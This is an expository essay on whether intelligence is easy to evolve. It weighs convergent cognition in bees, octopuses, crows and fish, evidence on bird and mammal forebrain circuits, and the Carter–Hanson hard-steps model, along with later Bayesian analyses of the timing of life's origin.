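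### Bees, octopuses, crows and fish

| Lineage | Last common ancestor with humans | What that ancestor probably had |
|---|---|---|
| Honeybees | At least 560 million years ago | Nerve cells in a very simple nervous system |
| Octopuses | The same ancestor | The same |
| Ray-finned fish, such as trout | More than 400 million years ago | A vertebrate brain, including a simple forebrain |
| Crows | 300–320 million years ago | The brain of an early land vertebrate |

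The worm-like ancestor in the first two rows also gave rise to nematodes and earthworms, so its nervous system did not lead inevitably to cleverness. It may still have been capable of some learning. The nematode *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and can learn to associate a smell with food. If the ancestor could do the same, bees and octopuses inherited simple association, and only their abilities beyond it are evidence that cognition evolved more than once.

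A honeybee's brain has a volume of about a cubic millimetre and fewer than a million neurons. *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (Giurfa, 2021) reviews experiments that tested whether such a brain can learn an abstract rule. In the original design, a bee entered a Y-shaped maze and passed a sample, such as a blue disc. It then chose between a blue arm and a yellow arm, and found sugar water only in the arm that matched the sample. The experimenters varied the sample and switched the rewarded side at random. After 60 trials, they replaced the colours with black-and-white gratings that were new to the bees, and the bees chose the grating that matched the sample. Bees trained on gratings also applied the rule to colours, and the rule transferred between odours and colours. Bees could also learn the opposite rule, choosing whichever option differed from the sample.

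In a later experiment, bees learned to choose the array with the same number of items as a sample, which had two or three. They still succeeded when the items changed in colour, shape and arrangement. With four items, they sometimes failed.

Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to having a concept. One suggestion is that matching is just flower constancy, a forager's habit of sticking to one kind of flower as long as it provides a reward. Giurfa replies that flower constancy depends on a reward from the flower, and the sample in the maze offers none. Flower constancy also wouldn't explain how bees learn to choose the option that differs. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* calls the bees' performance impressive and says that nobody has shown such transfer across the senses even in non-human primates. But it leaves open whether associative learning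 could explain the results without a concept.

Other experiments give more reason for caution. *High-Speed Videography Reveals How Honeybees Can Turn a Spatial Concept Learning Task Into a Simple Discrimination Task* reports that bees solved a test of spatial relations by flying in a stereotyped way and inspecting the parts of the pattern one after another, which reduced the problem to a simple discrimination. *Bumblebees distinguish floral scent patterns* reports that bees that had learned an arrangement of scents then preferred the same arrangement in a visual pattern. It also warns against reading much abstract thought into the result.

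The sameness rule may need only a simple mechanism. *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network* notes that researchers usually credit it to the mammalian neocortex or to parts of the bird forebrain. But Giurfa describes a network modelled on the mushroom bodies, the part of the bee brain that combines information from different senses, which reproduced the bees' success at both "same" and "different". A simple mechanism should be easier for evolution to find, but it would also mean that the bees' success demonstrates a smaller part of intelligence than the word "concept" suggests.

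Octopuses descend from the same worm but evolved separately. Shulman and Bostrom report that they have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles, and abilities that include memory, visual communication and tool use. Fiorito and Scotto (1992) let octopuses watch a trained octopus attack either a red ball or a white one. Most of the watchers then attacked the ball they had seen it choose. Finn, Tregenza and Norman (2009) observed wild octopuses in Indonesia stacking coconut shell halves, carrying them across the sea floor and later assembling them into a shelter. The biologists counted this as tool use because the shells were useless during the journey and made walking awkward.

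In the best-known corvid experiment, a New Caledonian crow named Betty bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food from the bottom of a vertical tube. She had not been trained to bend wire. When Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik (2002) repeated the test with only straight wire, she made and used a hook in nine of ten valid trials. Field biologists later found that wild crows of this species also bend plant stems into tools, so Betty may have been adapting an existing habit to a new material. Shulman and Bostrom add that crows pass on patterns of tool use and deceive one another to protect hidden food.

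Crows provide evidence about a shorter stretch of evolution than octopuses do, because they split from our lineage later and inherited more from our common ancestor. Elephants, which Shulman and Bostrom also discuss, provide evidence about an even shorter stretch, because their last common ancestor with people lived about 100 million years ago and already had a mammal's brain.

Newport and colleagues (2016) trained archerfish, which catch insects by spitting water at them, to spit at a picture of one human face. The fish then picked out this face from 44 unfamiliar ones with an average accuracy of 81%. They also succeeded in a second test that removed differences in colour, brightness and head shape. Archerfish have no neocortex and no evolutionary reason to recognise people. But fish are the weakest of the four cases, because the experiment doesn't show when their ancestors acquired the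 ability. Part of it may go back to the early vertebrates from which people also descend, and that part would be subject to the selection effect.

### The bird and mammal forebrain

Behaviour alone can't show whether crows and mammals evolved intelligence independently. Both have a pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which in mammals includes the neocortex. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) quotes the neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün on the puzzle that a bird with a 10-gram brain can do much the same things as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one. Perhaps birds and mammals inherited the circuits crucial to intelligence from their last common ancestor. If so, a crow's intelligence would show only that evolution can make good use of those circuits, which might themselves have needed extraordinary luck to evolve.

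The circuits look related. In birds, reptiles and mammals, one group of excitatory neurons (cells that stimulate other cells) receives signals from the thalamus, a relay station deeper in the brain. It passes them to a second group, which integrates them, and a third group sends the result out of the pallium. The three groups also share some of the genes that control development.

*Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, *Science*, February 2025) investigates the circuit's evolutionary history by studying how embryos build it. Amniotes are mammals, birds and reptiles. The researchers injected embryos with a chemical that marks newly formed cells, then checked where those cells ended up. If the animals had inherited the circuit from a common ancestor, its parts should form in the same order and in the same region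 of the embryo.

The chick's circuits developed differently from the mouse's. In one of the chick's two main circuits, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus formed first, whereas in the mouse other neurons formed before them. That chick circuit also grew from the ventral pallium, which in mammals mostly produces the amygdala and the olfactory cortex. The mammalian neocortex grows from the dorsal pallium. The chick's second circuit does come from the dorsal pallium, but unlike in the mouse, the time when a neuron formed did not predict its role at all. In geckos, one circuit formed in a mammal-like order and another in a bird-like order, although the samples were too small for statistical tests.

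The team also compared gene activity in 3,123 chick neurons and 3,634 mouse neurons that had formed early in development. The inhibitory neurons, which restrain other cells, were alike in the two species, but most of the excitatory neurons were different. When the researchers sorted the combined data into clusters, four of the six excitatory clusters came overwhelmingly from one species, while none of the four inhibitory clusters did.

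In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats. The comparison is apt, but it also shows why the evidence is limited. Birds and bats evolved wings separately, but both did so from an inherited forelimb. Birds and mammals likewise seem to have evolved their circuits separately from an inherited pallium with inherited inhibitory cells.

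Two other papers in the same issue of *Science* suggest that birds and mammals share a larger inheritance. Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, compared cells from chickens, mice and reptiles. They too found that most inhibitory types were shared and that many excitatory types had diverged. But excitatory cells in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, had changed little, and cells in a bird region called the mesopallium resembled those in the deep layers of the neocortex. In Heidelberg University's *Complex Evolution*, Zaremba concludes that these neurons probably have a common origin. Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, found a similar match using deep-learning models trained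 to recognise the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each type of cell. According to VIB's *A new view on 300 million years of brain evolution* (2025), this method can detect a shared regulatory pattern even where the DNA sequence has changed.

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found the same resemblance, but argue that the mesopallium has no direct counterpart in the mammalian circuit. Their case for convergence also assumes that inherited circuits keep the same developmental programme. An earlier study found that this held for the cerebellum, which develops in a closely conserved order across amniotes. Still, a circuit could survive while the way embryos build it changes, and Rueda-Alaña and colleagues accept that their method can't definitively rule this out. They consider it unlikely, partly because nobody has found such circuits in amphibians. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial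 regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* notes that researchers also still disagree about how many divisions the pallium has and which of them correspond across species. Any claim about corresponding regions depends on the answers to those questions.

Even a modest chance that birds inherited the trait makes its apparent second origin much weaker evidence that the trait is easy to evolve. If birds inherited it, they would have it whether it was easy or hard to evolve. With a 10% chance of inheritance, the probability of finding the trait in birds is about 96% on the easy hypothesis and 11% on the hard one, so the ratio of 95 to 1 drops to about 9 to 1. With a 50% chance, it drops to about 2 to 1. Better evidence about where the circuits came from can therefore help the argument more than evidence of the trait in another bird species.

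The three *Science* papers examined circuits that process sensory information in chickens, which are not known for their intelligence. They show that an important part of the circuitry for advanced cognition probably evolved more than once. The further abilities of crows must have evolved later, since other birds have these circuits without making tools.

### The stretch of evolution that convergence covers

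These cases support the claim that, given a planet like Earth and an animal like the worm-like ancestor, evolution can produce complex learning, memory and tool use without extraordinary luck. Octopuses provide most of the evidence for the whole path from that ancestor to these abilities. Bees add evidence about how much a tiny nervous system can learn, and crows support the later part of the path, from an early land vertebrate onwards. Shulman concludes that convergence rules out a hard step much after the Cambrian on the way to this level of intelligence.

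The claim does not cover anything the clever lineages share, such as a favourable planet, nerve cells or, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest, some obscure genetic mechanism in the worm. Convergence also extends only as far as the abilities of the cleverest animals outside our own lineage, since no separate lineage has reached human level.

Within these limits, the octopus evidence still rules out some ways in which intelligence could have been hard to evolve. It is now difficult to maintain that flexible learning was the great barrier and that simple nervous systems almost never got past it, unless octopus learning differs in kind from the learning that led to us. Without the octopus evidence, that suspicion would have been reasonable.

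### Whether these brains could be extended

This last possibility is the main doubt about convergence. Shulman and Bostrom compare clever animals to chess programs, which beat people using methods that do not carry over to other problems. An octopus or a crow might behave like an early human ancestor while relying on a design that evolution could never have extended to human-level intelligence. We would then learn little from its existence about how hard it was for evolution to find a design that could be extended.

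The Poisson model shows why counting clever animals can't remove this doubt. Suppose that clever lineages are common, with an average of 3 per planet, but that only one design in a million can be extended to human level. Observers will be very rare, but each will belong to a lineage with an extensible design and will find an average of 3 other clever lineages on its planet. If one design in a thousand were extensible, observers would be a thousand times more common, but each would still find an average of 3, so the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is 1. Octopuses and crows are some evidence that cleverness is easy to evolve, but they provide no evidence about how often a clever design is extensible. They also don't rule out the possibility, raised by Shulman, that all these lineages inherited an extensible design from a worm that had one by luck.

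One reply is that these animals seem much more general than a chess program, which can only play chess. A crow makes tools, hides food and keeps track of which other birds might steal it. Bees applied a rule they had learned with colours to patterns and smells. Shulman and Bostrom accept that the intelligence of octopuses and corvids appears substantially general, but they still recommend discounting the evidence to the extent that one doubts this intelligence could scale. The bee experiments show that an animal may pass a test of abstraction by using a clever flight path, so passing such a test is not enough to establish general intelligence.

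The neural evidence supports a better reply, at least for birds. If birds and mammals separately arrived at similar circuits, there may be few good ways to build such a brain, and the bird's way may be about as extensible as ours. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found some support for this when they simulated the growth of chick and mouse circuits with a mathematical model. The circuits developed on different schedules but produced similar patterns of spontaneous activity, and the researchers suggest that similar demands for efficiency shaped both. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL*, found that two visual areas of the pigeon pallium are connected in both directions, with one direction dominant. Visual areas in mammals also send signals both ways.

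This reply is weaker for octopuses. The neuroscientist Maria Antonietta Tosches told Quanta Magazine that vertebrates have "limited degrees of freedom" for building an intelligent brain, but called the world beyond vertebrates "a Wild West". This complicates the argument, because octopuses cover the longest stretch of evolution, but their brains are so unlike ours that it is hard to tell whether they could be extended. Bird brains are easier to compare with ours, partly because birds inherited so much from an ancestor they share with us.

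But a design that evolution hasn't extended may still be extensible. Extra weight is a serious disadvantage for flying birds. Most octopuses live for only a year or two and never meet their parents, so they have little time to benefit from learning and little opportunity to pass on what they learn. Shulman and Bostrom observe more generally that a short life reduces the value of intelligence, and that a larger brain uses more energy and slows maturation. Evolution may have stopped increasing intelligence in crows and octopuses because the disadvantages would have outweighed the benefits.

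A poor nervous system design could also stop a better one from evolving. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a planet on which the first nervous systems evolve quickly and fill every niche where a more extensible kind could have evolved. Most such planets would have plenty of animals but never any observers. On the few where the first design happened to be good, evolution would follow its usual timetable, so observers could not tell from the dates of their own history how lucky they had been.

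## What the dates of early steps can show: the hard-steps model

Convergent evolution provides no evidence about prerequisites that every clever animal inherited, such as life, eukaryotic cells and nerve cells. For these, we have little evidence besides dates. An early date is much weaker evidence that a step was easy than it seems, even though we would expect an improbable step to take a long time. The inference from early to easy has some force when the gap between two steps is very short.

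### Carter's coincidence

Earth's habitable window, the period during which it can support the kind of life in question, opened about 4.4 billion years ago, when the first oceans formed. The brightening Sun will probably close it in about 1.1 billion years. Humans therefore appeared four fifths of the way through a window of about 5.5 billion years.

The physicist Brandon Carter thought this was a strange coincidence. The length of the window depends on how fast the Sun burns its hydrogen, while the time evolution needs depends on mutations, populations and ecology, with no obvious connection between the two. Before looking at the record, one might therefore expect that observers typically take either far less time to evolve than the window allows or far more. As Shulman and Bostrom put the argument, only a small part of a suitably broad range of guesses lies between 1 billion and 10 billion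 years.

Suppose that observers arise at random after an average of 440 million years, far less than the window. The chance that a planet would still be without them after 4.4 billion years is $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000, so our late arrival would be very surprising. Now suppose that the average is a trillion years. Nearly all planets fail to produce observers, but the few that succeed do so at a more or less random point in their windows. About a fifth of those succeed in the last fifth of the window, so our late arrival would be unsurprising.

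A typical time of a few billion years would also explain the dates. Carter's argument sets that possibility aside only because it would be a coincidence, so a biologist with independent reasons to expect evolution to take billions of years, such as the slow buildup of oxygen, need not accept the conclusion. *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (Carter and McCrea, 1983) used the longer estimate of the Sun's useful life accepted at the time, and concluded that the chain leading to humans included at least one highly improbable link, but probably not more than two.

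Researchers now call such links hard steps, meaning prerequisites whose expected waiting time is longer than the planet's habitable window. Whether a step is hard therefore depends on the time available. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, gives the example of throwing two sixes in a row, which is easy with hundreds of throws but hard with only a dozen.

### Five locks and one hour

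In a 1998 paper, *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, the economist Robin Hanson explained how a deadline affects the dates of hard steps. In his example, someone has an hour to pick five locks in order, trying combinations at random without remembering which ones have failed. The locks have one, two, three, four and five dials, with ten numbers on each dial. Only about one attempt in 10,000 opens all five locks within the hour, and we hear only about the successes.

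| Lock | Average time with no deadline (hours) | Average time among successes (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | | 0.24 |

The two easy locks take about as long as they normally would. The two hardest take the same time, although one is ten times harder than the other. Someone who spends fifty minutes on one hard lock has ten minutes for the other and will almost certainly fail, so in most successful attempts every hard lock happened to open quickly. Shulman and Bostrom add that even a lock with an expected time of a million years would take about a quarter of an hour in successful attempts.

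A biologist who knew only the times from successful attempts could identify the easy locks but could not rank the hard ones by difficulty.

### Why the difficulties cancel

Suppose that observers need $n$ hard steps, in a fixed order, within a window of length $T$. Once step $i$ becomes possible, it has a constant chance $\lambda_i$ per unit of time of happening. Assume that each step is so hard that $\lambda_i T$ is much less than 1. The chance that the steps happen in short intervals around the times $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_n$ is then very nearly

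$$\lambda_1 \lambda_2 \cdots \lambda_n \, dt_1 \, dt_2 \cdots dt_n$$

The exact expression also includes the chance that each step did not happen sooner, but for very hard steps that chance is close to 1. The dates do not appear in the product, so every ordered set of dates in the window is about equally likely.

To find the chance that all $n$ steps are complete by time $t$, add up this product over all the ordered sets of dates before $t$. If order did not matter, the sets would fill a volume of $t^n$. Only one of the $n!$ possible orders counts, so

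$$P(\text{complete by } t) \approx \lambda_1 \lambda_2 \cdots \lambda_n \, \frac{t^n}{n!}$$

Observers see only planets where the chain was complete by $T$. Dividing by the same expression with $T$ in place of $t$ gives

$$P(\text{complete by } t \mid \text{complete by } T) \approx \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n$$

The $\lambda$s have cancelled. They determine how many planets succeed, but they have almost no effect on the timetable of those that do.

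Drawing $n$ dates at random from the window and then sorting them would produce the same timetable. The dates cut the window into $n+1$ pieces, each with the same average length, so the average date of the $r$th step is

$$\bar{t}_r = \frac{rT}{n+1}$$

With four hard steps in a window of 5.5 billion years, the steps occur on average 1.1, 2.2, 3.3 and 4.4 billion years after the window opens, and the last of these times is the present.

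### How many hard steps fit

On average, the time between the final step and the end of the window is as long as the gaps between steps, so it gives a rough estimate of how many steps there were. If the window were 10 billion years long and half of it remained, the natural estimate would be one step. With about a fifth remaining, the estimate is four.

Hanson calculated how surprising our date would be if there were seven hard steps. We have used 4.4 of 5.5 billion years, or 0.8 of the window, so the share of planets with observers that finish as early as Earth did is $0.8^7$, or about 21%, which makes our date not very surprising. With 13 steps, the share falls to about 5%, and with 100 it is 2 in 10 billion. Hard steps can therefore have been extremely improbable, but there cannot have been very many of them. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect could not have sped up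 human evolution steadily over the last few billion years, since that would have taken hundreds or thousands of hard steps. Any extraordinary luck on the way from worm to fish must therefore have been limited to a few particular events.

The evidence for any exact number of hard steps is weak. The chance of completing $n$ steps at this point in the window is proportional to $n \times 0.8^{n-1}$, which is the same for four steps as for five and only about twice as high as for one. In *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life*, Watson (2008) assumed that complex life has about a billion years left and found that a small number of very difficult steps could account for our late arrival. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) reports that Watson's best fit was four steps, and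 that a later analysis found up to 12 within the 95% interval. The magazine Nautilus describes seven candidates that Watson considered, including the origin of the genetic code and the joining of separate replicating molecules into chromosomes.

Carter preferred five steps if life began on Earth, and six if it began on Mars. The six are the origin of life, photosynthetic bacteria (3.5 billion years ago), eukaryotic cells (between 2.5 and 1.8 billion), sexual reproduction (1.2 billion), large multicellular animals (0.6 billion) and humans. The last five are separated by an average of about 0.8 billion years, which is close to what the model predicts. But Carter acknowledges that the random scatter in each date is at least as large as the spacing, so many other lists would fit about as well. The list matters for the waypoint argument because it places a hard step at the appearance of animals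 and no other until humans. If so, the evolution of animals could have required luck, while fish and insects would have followed fairly easily.

The window could also be longer than these estimates assume. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, note that a longer future for complex life implies proportionally fewer hard steps. If 1.8 billion years remain, the upper end of their range, the natural estimate falls to two or three hard steps. Having fewer hard steps would not by itself make observers common, because even a single step can be extremely improbable.

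### Dating a fish-level brain

Suppose that observers must have an ancestor with a brain about as capable as a fish's, and that evolving this brain is the only hard step. If its expected waiting time is ten times the habitable window, then on planets where the brain evolves in time, it appears on average 2.70 billion years after the window opens. If the waiting time is a million times the window, the average is 2.75 billion years. Earth's first known fish lived about 3.9 billion years after the window opened. That date favours the longer waiting time over the shorter one by a factor of only 1.02, which is too small to distinguish them.

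The model does constrain when hard steps are likely to have happened. Assume that there were five, and that the fifth was the arrival of humans, now. The other four then behave like random draws from the past 4.4 billion years. The chance that at least one of them falls in the last 540 million years, the period in which fish, insects, mammals and apes all appeared, is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{0.54}{4.4}\right)^4 \approx 41\%$$

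With three hard steps instead of five, the figure is 23%. The dates are therefore quite compatible with a hard step between the first fish and the first apes. The evidence against such a step comes from octopuses and crows, and it applies only to abilities that those animals share with us.

The same calculation for the last 6 million years, roughly the time since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees, gives about 0.5%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude with high confidence that at most one hard step has occurred in that time. The one step they allow is an assumption of the calculation, which treats the arrival of humans as hard.

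Short gaps are more informative. The first nervous systems probably evolved around 580 million years ago, and small fish existed by 518 million years ago. If getting from one to the other was one of five hard steps, the chance of completing it within about 60 million years was 5%. If it typically took 60 million years, the chance was 63%. The short gap therefore favours the second hypothesis by about 12 to 1, and this ratio doesn't depend on how hard the step was under the first hypothesis.

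This result is useful because the presence of a fish-level brain on the human line is almost no evidence by itself. But the first nervous systems might be as old as 635 million years, which would raise the 5% to about 10%. Anyone who searches a long record for two events close together will also find some by chance. And the result covers only the brains of Cambrian fish.

The strength of evidence from dates is also limited. Even if the step were almost instantaneous, the ratio could not exceed about 19 to 1, because a hard step would have finished this quickly on 5% of planets with observers. A side branch that observers do not depend on can count against extreme difficulty by a factor of a billion or more, but dates never can, because the model predicts the same timing for all very hard steps.

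### Whether early life must be easy

The origin of life is the oldest prerequisite, and its date has received the most statistical attention. Many people have inferred from life's early start that it begins easily wherever conditions resemble those of the young Earth.

On the hard-steps model, an early start to life is only mildly surprising, because a late start would usually leave too little time for the other hard steps. If life was the first of five such steps, then on planets with observers it would begin on average about 0.9 billion years after the window opened, and on about 17% of those planets it would begin within the first 0.2 billion years.

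Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, treated the origin of life as a random event with an unknown constant rate, and required it to happen early enough for observers to follow. They tried three fixed lengths of time for observers to evolve and three priors for the rate (a prior describes how likely each rate is thought to be before seeing the evidence). Life's early date favoured higher rates, but the choice of prior affected the result far more. Under plausible priors, the evidence was consistent with an arbitrarily low chance of life. They noted that a single case of life with a separate origin, on Earth or elsewhere, would be much stronger evidence.

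Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, objected to assuming a fixed time for intelligence to evolve, since nobody knows how long it takes. Kipping treated the rates at which life and intelligence arise as unknown, and compared extreme hypotheses in which each arises either very quickly or very slowly. Intelligence took four billion years to arise on Earth, which rules out a very fast origin. The remaining hypotheses are that life arises quickly and intelligence slowly, or that both arise slowly.

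The ratio between these can be derived from the sorted draws. Let $t_L$ be the time by which life had appeared, and consider a short interval of length $d$ in which intelligence arrives. If life is fast, intelligence is a single random draw from the window, and the chance that it lands in the interval is $d/T$. If life is slow too, there are two sorted draws, and the chance that the first lands before $t_L$ and the second in the interval is $2 t_L d / T^2$. Dividing the first chance by the second gives

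$$\frac{P(\text{dates} \mid \text{fast life})}{P(\text{dates} \mid \text{slow life})} = \frac{T}{2t_L}$$

The ratio is 2.8 if the window is 5.3 billion years and life was present after 0.94 billion years, the date of the oldest undisputed microfossils. Using disputed carbon traces in crystals 4.1 billion years old instead raises it to 8.7. Kipping calls these minimum values because allowing intelligence to evolve faster increases the ratio. The same analysis gave weak odds of 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely evolve again if Earth's history were repeated.

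An older date for life's last common ancestor strengthened the case that life begins quickly on Earth-like planets. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, put the ancestor at 4.2 billion years ago, 0.2 billion years after the oceans formed. This gave odds of 13 to 1, above the conventional threshold of 10 to 1 for strong evidence. The odds stayed above 11 to 1 however much longer the window lasts. They would be at least 10 to 1 even if intelligence had evolved half a billion years earlier, in an unknown Cambrian civilisation. Kipping cautions that the new date may not survive scrutiny and that conditions like those on the early Earth may be rare.

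The model behind these odds assumes only one random event between life and intelligence. If several hard steps had to follow the origin of life, an early start is less surprising under the slow hypothesis, because life had to begin early enough to leave time for them all. Extending the calculation to a chain of $n$ hard steps, which may or may not include the origin of life, reduces the odds considerably.

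| Earliest evidence of life | Odds for fast life if one hard step follows | Odds if four hard steps follow |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland stromatolites, mounds built by microbes (3.7 billion years ago) | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Carbon traces (4.1 billion) | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| Last common ancestor (4.2 billion) | 13 | 5.6 |

Kipping's minimum therefore holds only if a single step led from the origin of life to intelligence. Someone who accepts Carter's or Watson's count should use a figure closer to those in the right-hand column. A person who began with odds of 9 to 1 against life starting quickly would end up 59% confident that it does using Kipping's latest figure, but only 38% confident if four hard steps followed.

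Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, explain why researchers have used different formulas for the same evidence. One formula takes the present date as given and asks what the date of life adds. Another, a simplified version of Kipping's, treats both dates as evidence. Both are correct, and Brewer and colleagues add a third factor for the fact that anybody exists:

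$$1 - e^{-N\lambda T}$$

Here $N$ is the number of habitable planets and $\lambda$ is the rate at which life begins on each. This factor is close to 1 unless $\lambda$ is so low that life would probably begin nowhere. In a large universe, $\lambda$ can fall by many orders of magnitude before that happens, and the evidence fits all the rates in that range almost equally well. Brewer and colleagues conclude that the early date does not rule out pessimistic views of how common life is. Their derivation assumes that the number of observers on a planet does not depend on when life began there, which they admit may be unrealistic.

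Kipping and the more cautious researchers disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. The early date favours a fast origin of life over a slow one by only a modest factor, however slow the alternative. It cannot distinguish life that begins on one suitable planet in a thousand from life that begins on one in a trillion. How plausible the slow hypotheses are before considering the date is a question for chemistry.

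### Four transitions and a very wide prior

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues applied this reasoning to a longer chain. They fixed the number of steps and used the dates to estimate how long each step should be expected to take, whereas most earlier work assumed that the steps were hard and estimated their number. Their transitions were the origin of life (by 3.8 billion years ago in the main version), eukaryotic cells (1.8 billion), sexual reproduction (1.2 billion) and human intelligence, including language (now). They chose these because they considered each one necessary for intelligent life on Earth and its difficulty very uncertain.

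Each expected waiting time had a log-uniform prior, which gives equal weight to every factor of ten. The prior ranged from a few minutes, about as fast as bacteria can divide, to 10 billion billion years. For each combination of waiting times, the analysis calculated the chance that a planet would complete all the transitions within 5.2 billion years.

| Transitions in the model | Belief in a chance above 1%, before the dates | The same belief, after the dates | Belief in a chance above 1 in a trillion, after the dates |
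|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 25% |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 27% | 0.2% | 5.9% |
| Life, eukaryotes, sex, intelligence | 18% | 0.03% | 1.4% |

The dates make a good chance of success less credible because they rule out fast transitions. A step that usually takes a million years would not have taken a billion. Because of the selection effect, the dates do not rule out slow transitions. Without a correction for this effect, the model would imply that all the transitions were almost certain to occur within 100 billion years.

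How rare the model makes intelligence depends mostly on the longest waiting time the prior allows. Beyond a certain waiting time, the evidence fits all longer ones equally well, so each factor of ten added to the top of the range makes extreme rarity more probable, and fossil evidence cannot offset this. With three transitions, the maximum waiting time would have to be as low as about 40 billion years for the model to give even a 10% probability to a chance of success above 10%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a limit unreasonably low, because a chain of 300 amino acids could fold in more than $10^{285}$ ways, and a process that had to find one arrangement by blind search would never finish. Their argument is a good reason to allow enormous waiting times, but it gives little support for spreading belief evenly across them, which the precise percentages in the table rely on.

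Several discoveries would overturn their conclusion. The strongest evidence would be a second independent origin of one of the transitions, the kind of evidence that exists for multicellular life, which has evolved more than 40 times. Earlier fossils would be much weaker evidence. Eukaryotes 3 billion years old would still be compatible with an expected waiting time of over a trillion years, though life within 5 million years of the start of the habitable window would be enough to show that its origin was not extremely improbable. A much longer habitable window would also undermine the result. Letting the transition rates change with the environment weakened the result but did not reverse it. Adopting SIA eliminates the extremely slow rates.

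The paper does little to locate the difficulty within animal evolution. In the four-transition model, everything from the first sexual reproduction to human language is one step lasting 1.2 billion years, which includes the origins of nervous systems, fish, mammals and apes. If that step was extraordinarily improbable, the improbable part might have been the first nerve cell or language, and a fish-level brain could have been easy to evolve in either case.

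A further assumption is that intelligent life elsewhere needs similar transitions. In an exchange of letters, Hanson and Lineweaver disagree about whether "advanced life" is a category that could include species on other planets. Lineweaver, an astrobiologist, argues that any group broad enough to include both humans and aliens should also include our closest relatives on Earth. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues partly answer the worry that intelligence could evolve by other routes. If a much easier route existed, most observers would have evolved that way, and we should expect to find it in our own past.

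Red dwarfs make up about three quarters of all stars and can last for a trillion years. If their planets were as suitable as Earth, the rule that success grows as $t^n$ would make the final transition between 10,000 and 10 billion times more likely there, depending on the number of steps, and almost all observers would live around them. Because we orbit a yellow star instead, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that planets around red dwarfs are at least 10,000 times less hospitable to complex life. They expect climate models or other existing tools to be able to test this.

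## Other explanations for late and single-origin steps

The case for hard steps is that humans arrived late in the Earth's habitable window and that several of their prerequisites seem to have evolved only once. In 1986, the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler made the second observation a test, counting a step as hard only if it had happened just once. But a trait that appears to have evolved only once, called a single-origin innovation, may still have been easy to evolve.

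In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose a history of life with no hard steps. They consider the five most popular candidates from earlier lists: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotic cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. They grant that these look like hard steps, because each belongs to a single branch of the tree of life and the gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, close to the even spacing the model predicts. But they think slow changes in the planet can explain the dates, and that an innovation can look unique without having needed any luck.

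### Windows that opened late

Carter ruled out the idea that intelligence normally evolves quickly, arguing that nothing obvious could have delayed ours so much. Mills and colleagues answer that, to geologists, a lack of oxygen is an obvious candidate. The early atmosphere contained almost none, and oxygen settled near its present level only after about 90% of Earth's history had passed.

| What needs oxygen | Amount needed, as a share of today's level | When the air first contained that much |
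|---|---|---|
| Eukaryotic cells | 0.001–0.4% | By about 2.2 billion years ago |
| Multicellular animals | Perhaps 0.1–1% | Disputed |
| Humans | 53–59% | Reliably from 420–400 million years ago |
| Open fires, and so industry | About 88% | At about the same time as for humans |

On this view, humans appeared late because they could not have survived much earlier, and they are not late when measured from the time they could have survived. If the window for humans opened 400 million years ago and the biosphere has another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years, the range that Mills and colleagues cite, then humans arrived between 17% and 29% of the way through it. But the figure of 53–59% comes from the highest places where people live permanently. It reflects what human bodies tolerate, and observers with a different physiology might manage with less.

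The explanation also works only if oxygen was likely to build up in the atmosphere in time. Mills and colleagues cite models in which this happens given enough time once microbes have evolved oxygen-producing photosynthesis, but they accept that a planet with a different mass or composition might never build up enough oxygen. If the rise of oxygen was itself improbable, the hard steps would be geological rather than biological.

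The environmental account removes Carter's main reason for believing in hard steps, but it doesn't show that any particular step was easy. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have falsified the hard-steps model, and they write in *Evolving intelligent life took billions of years*, an article for general readers in The Space Review, that "hard steps could still exist".

### How an easy innovation can look unique

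Perhaps other lineages evolved the same innovation and died out. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij investigated this in 2006 by comparing 23 innovations that biologists regarded as unique with 55 that had evolved repeatedly. According to Live Science, most of the unique ones, apart from human language, were more than half a billion years old, while many of the repeated ones were much younger. We would expect this if evidence of second origins disappears over time. Vermeij also looked at traits that several lineages had evolved fairly recently, such as a tooth that some marine snails use to attack prey. Between 50% and 75% of the lineages with a fossil record contained five species or fewer, and groups that small can easily die out and leave no evidence that they existed.

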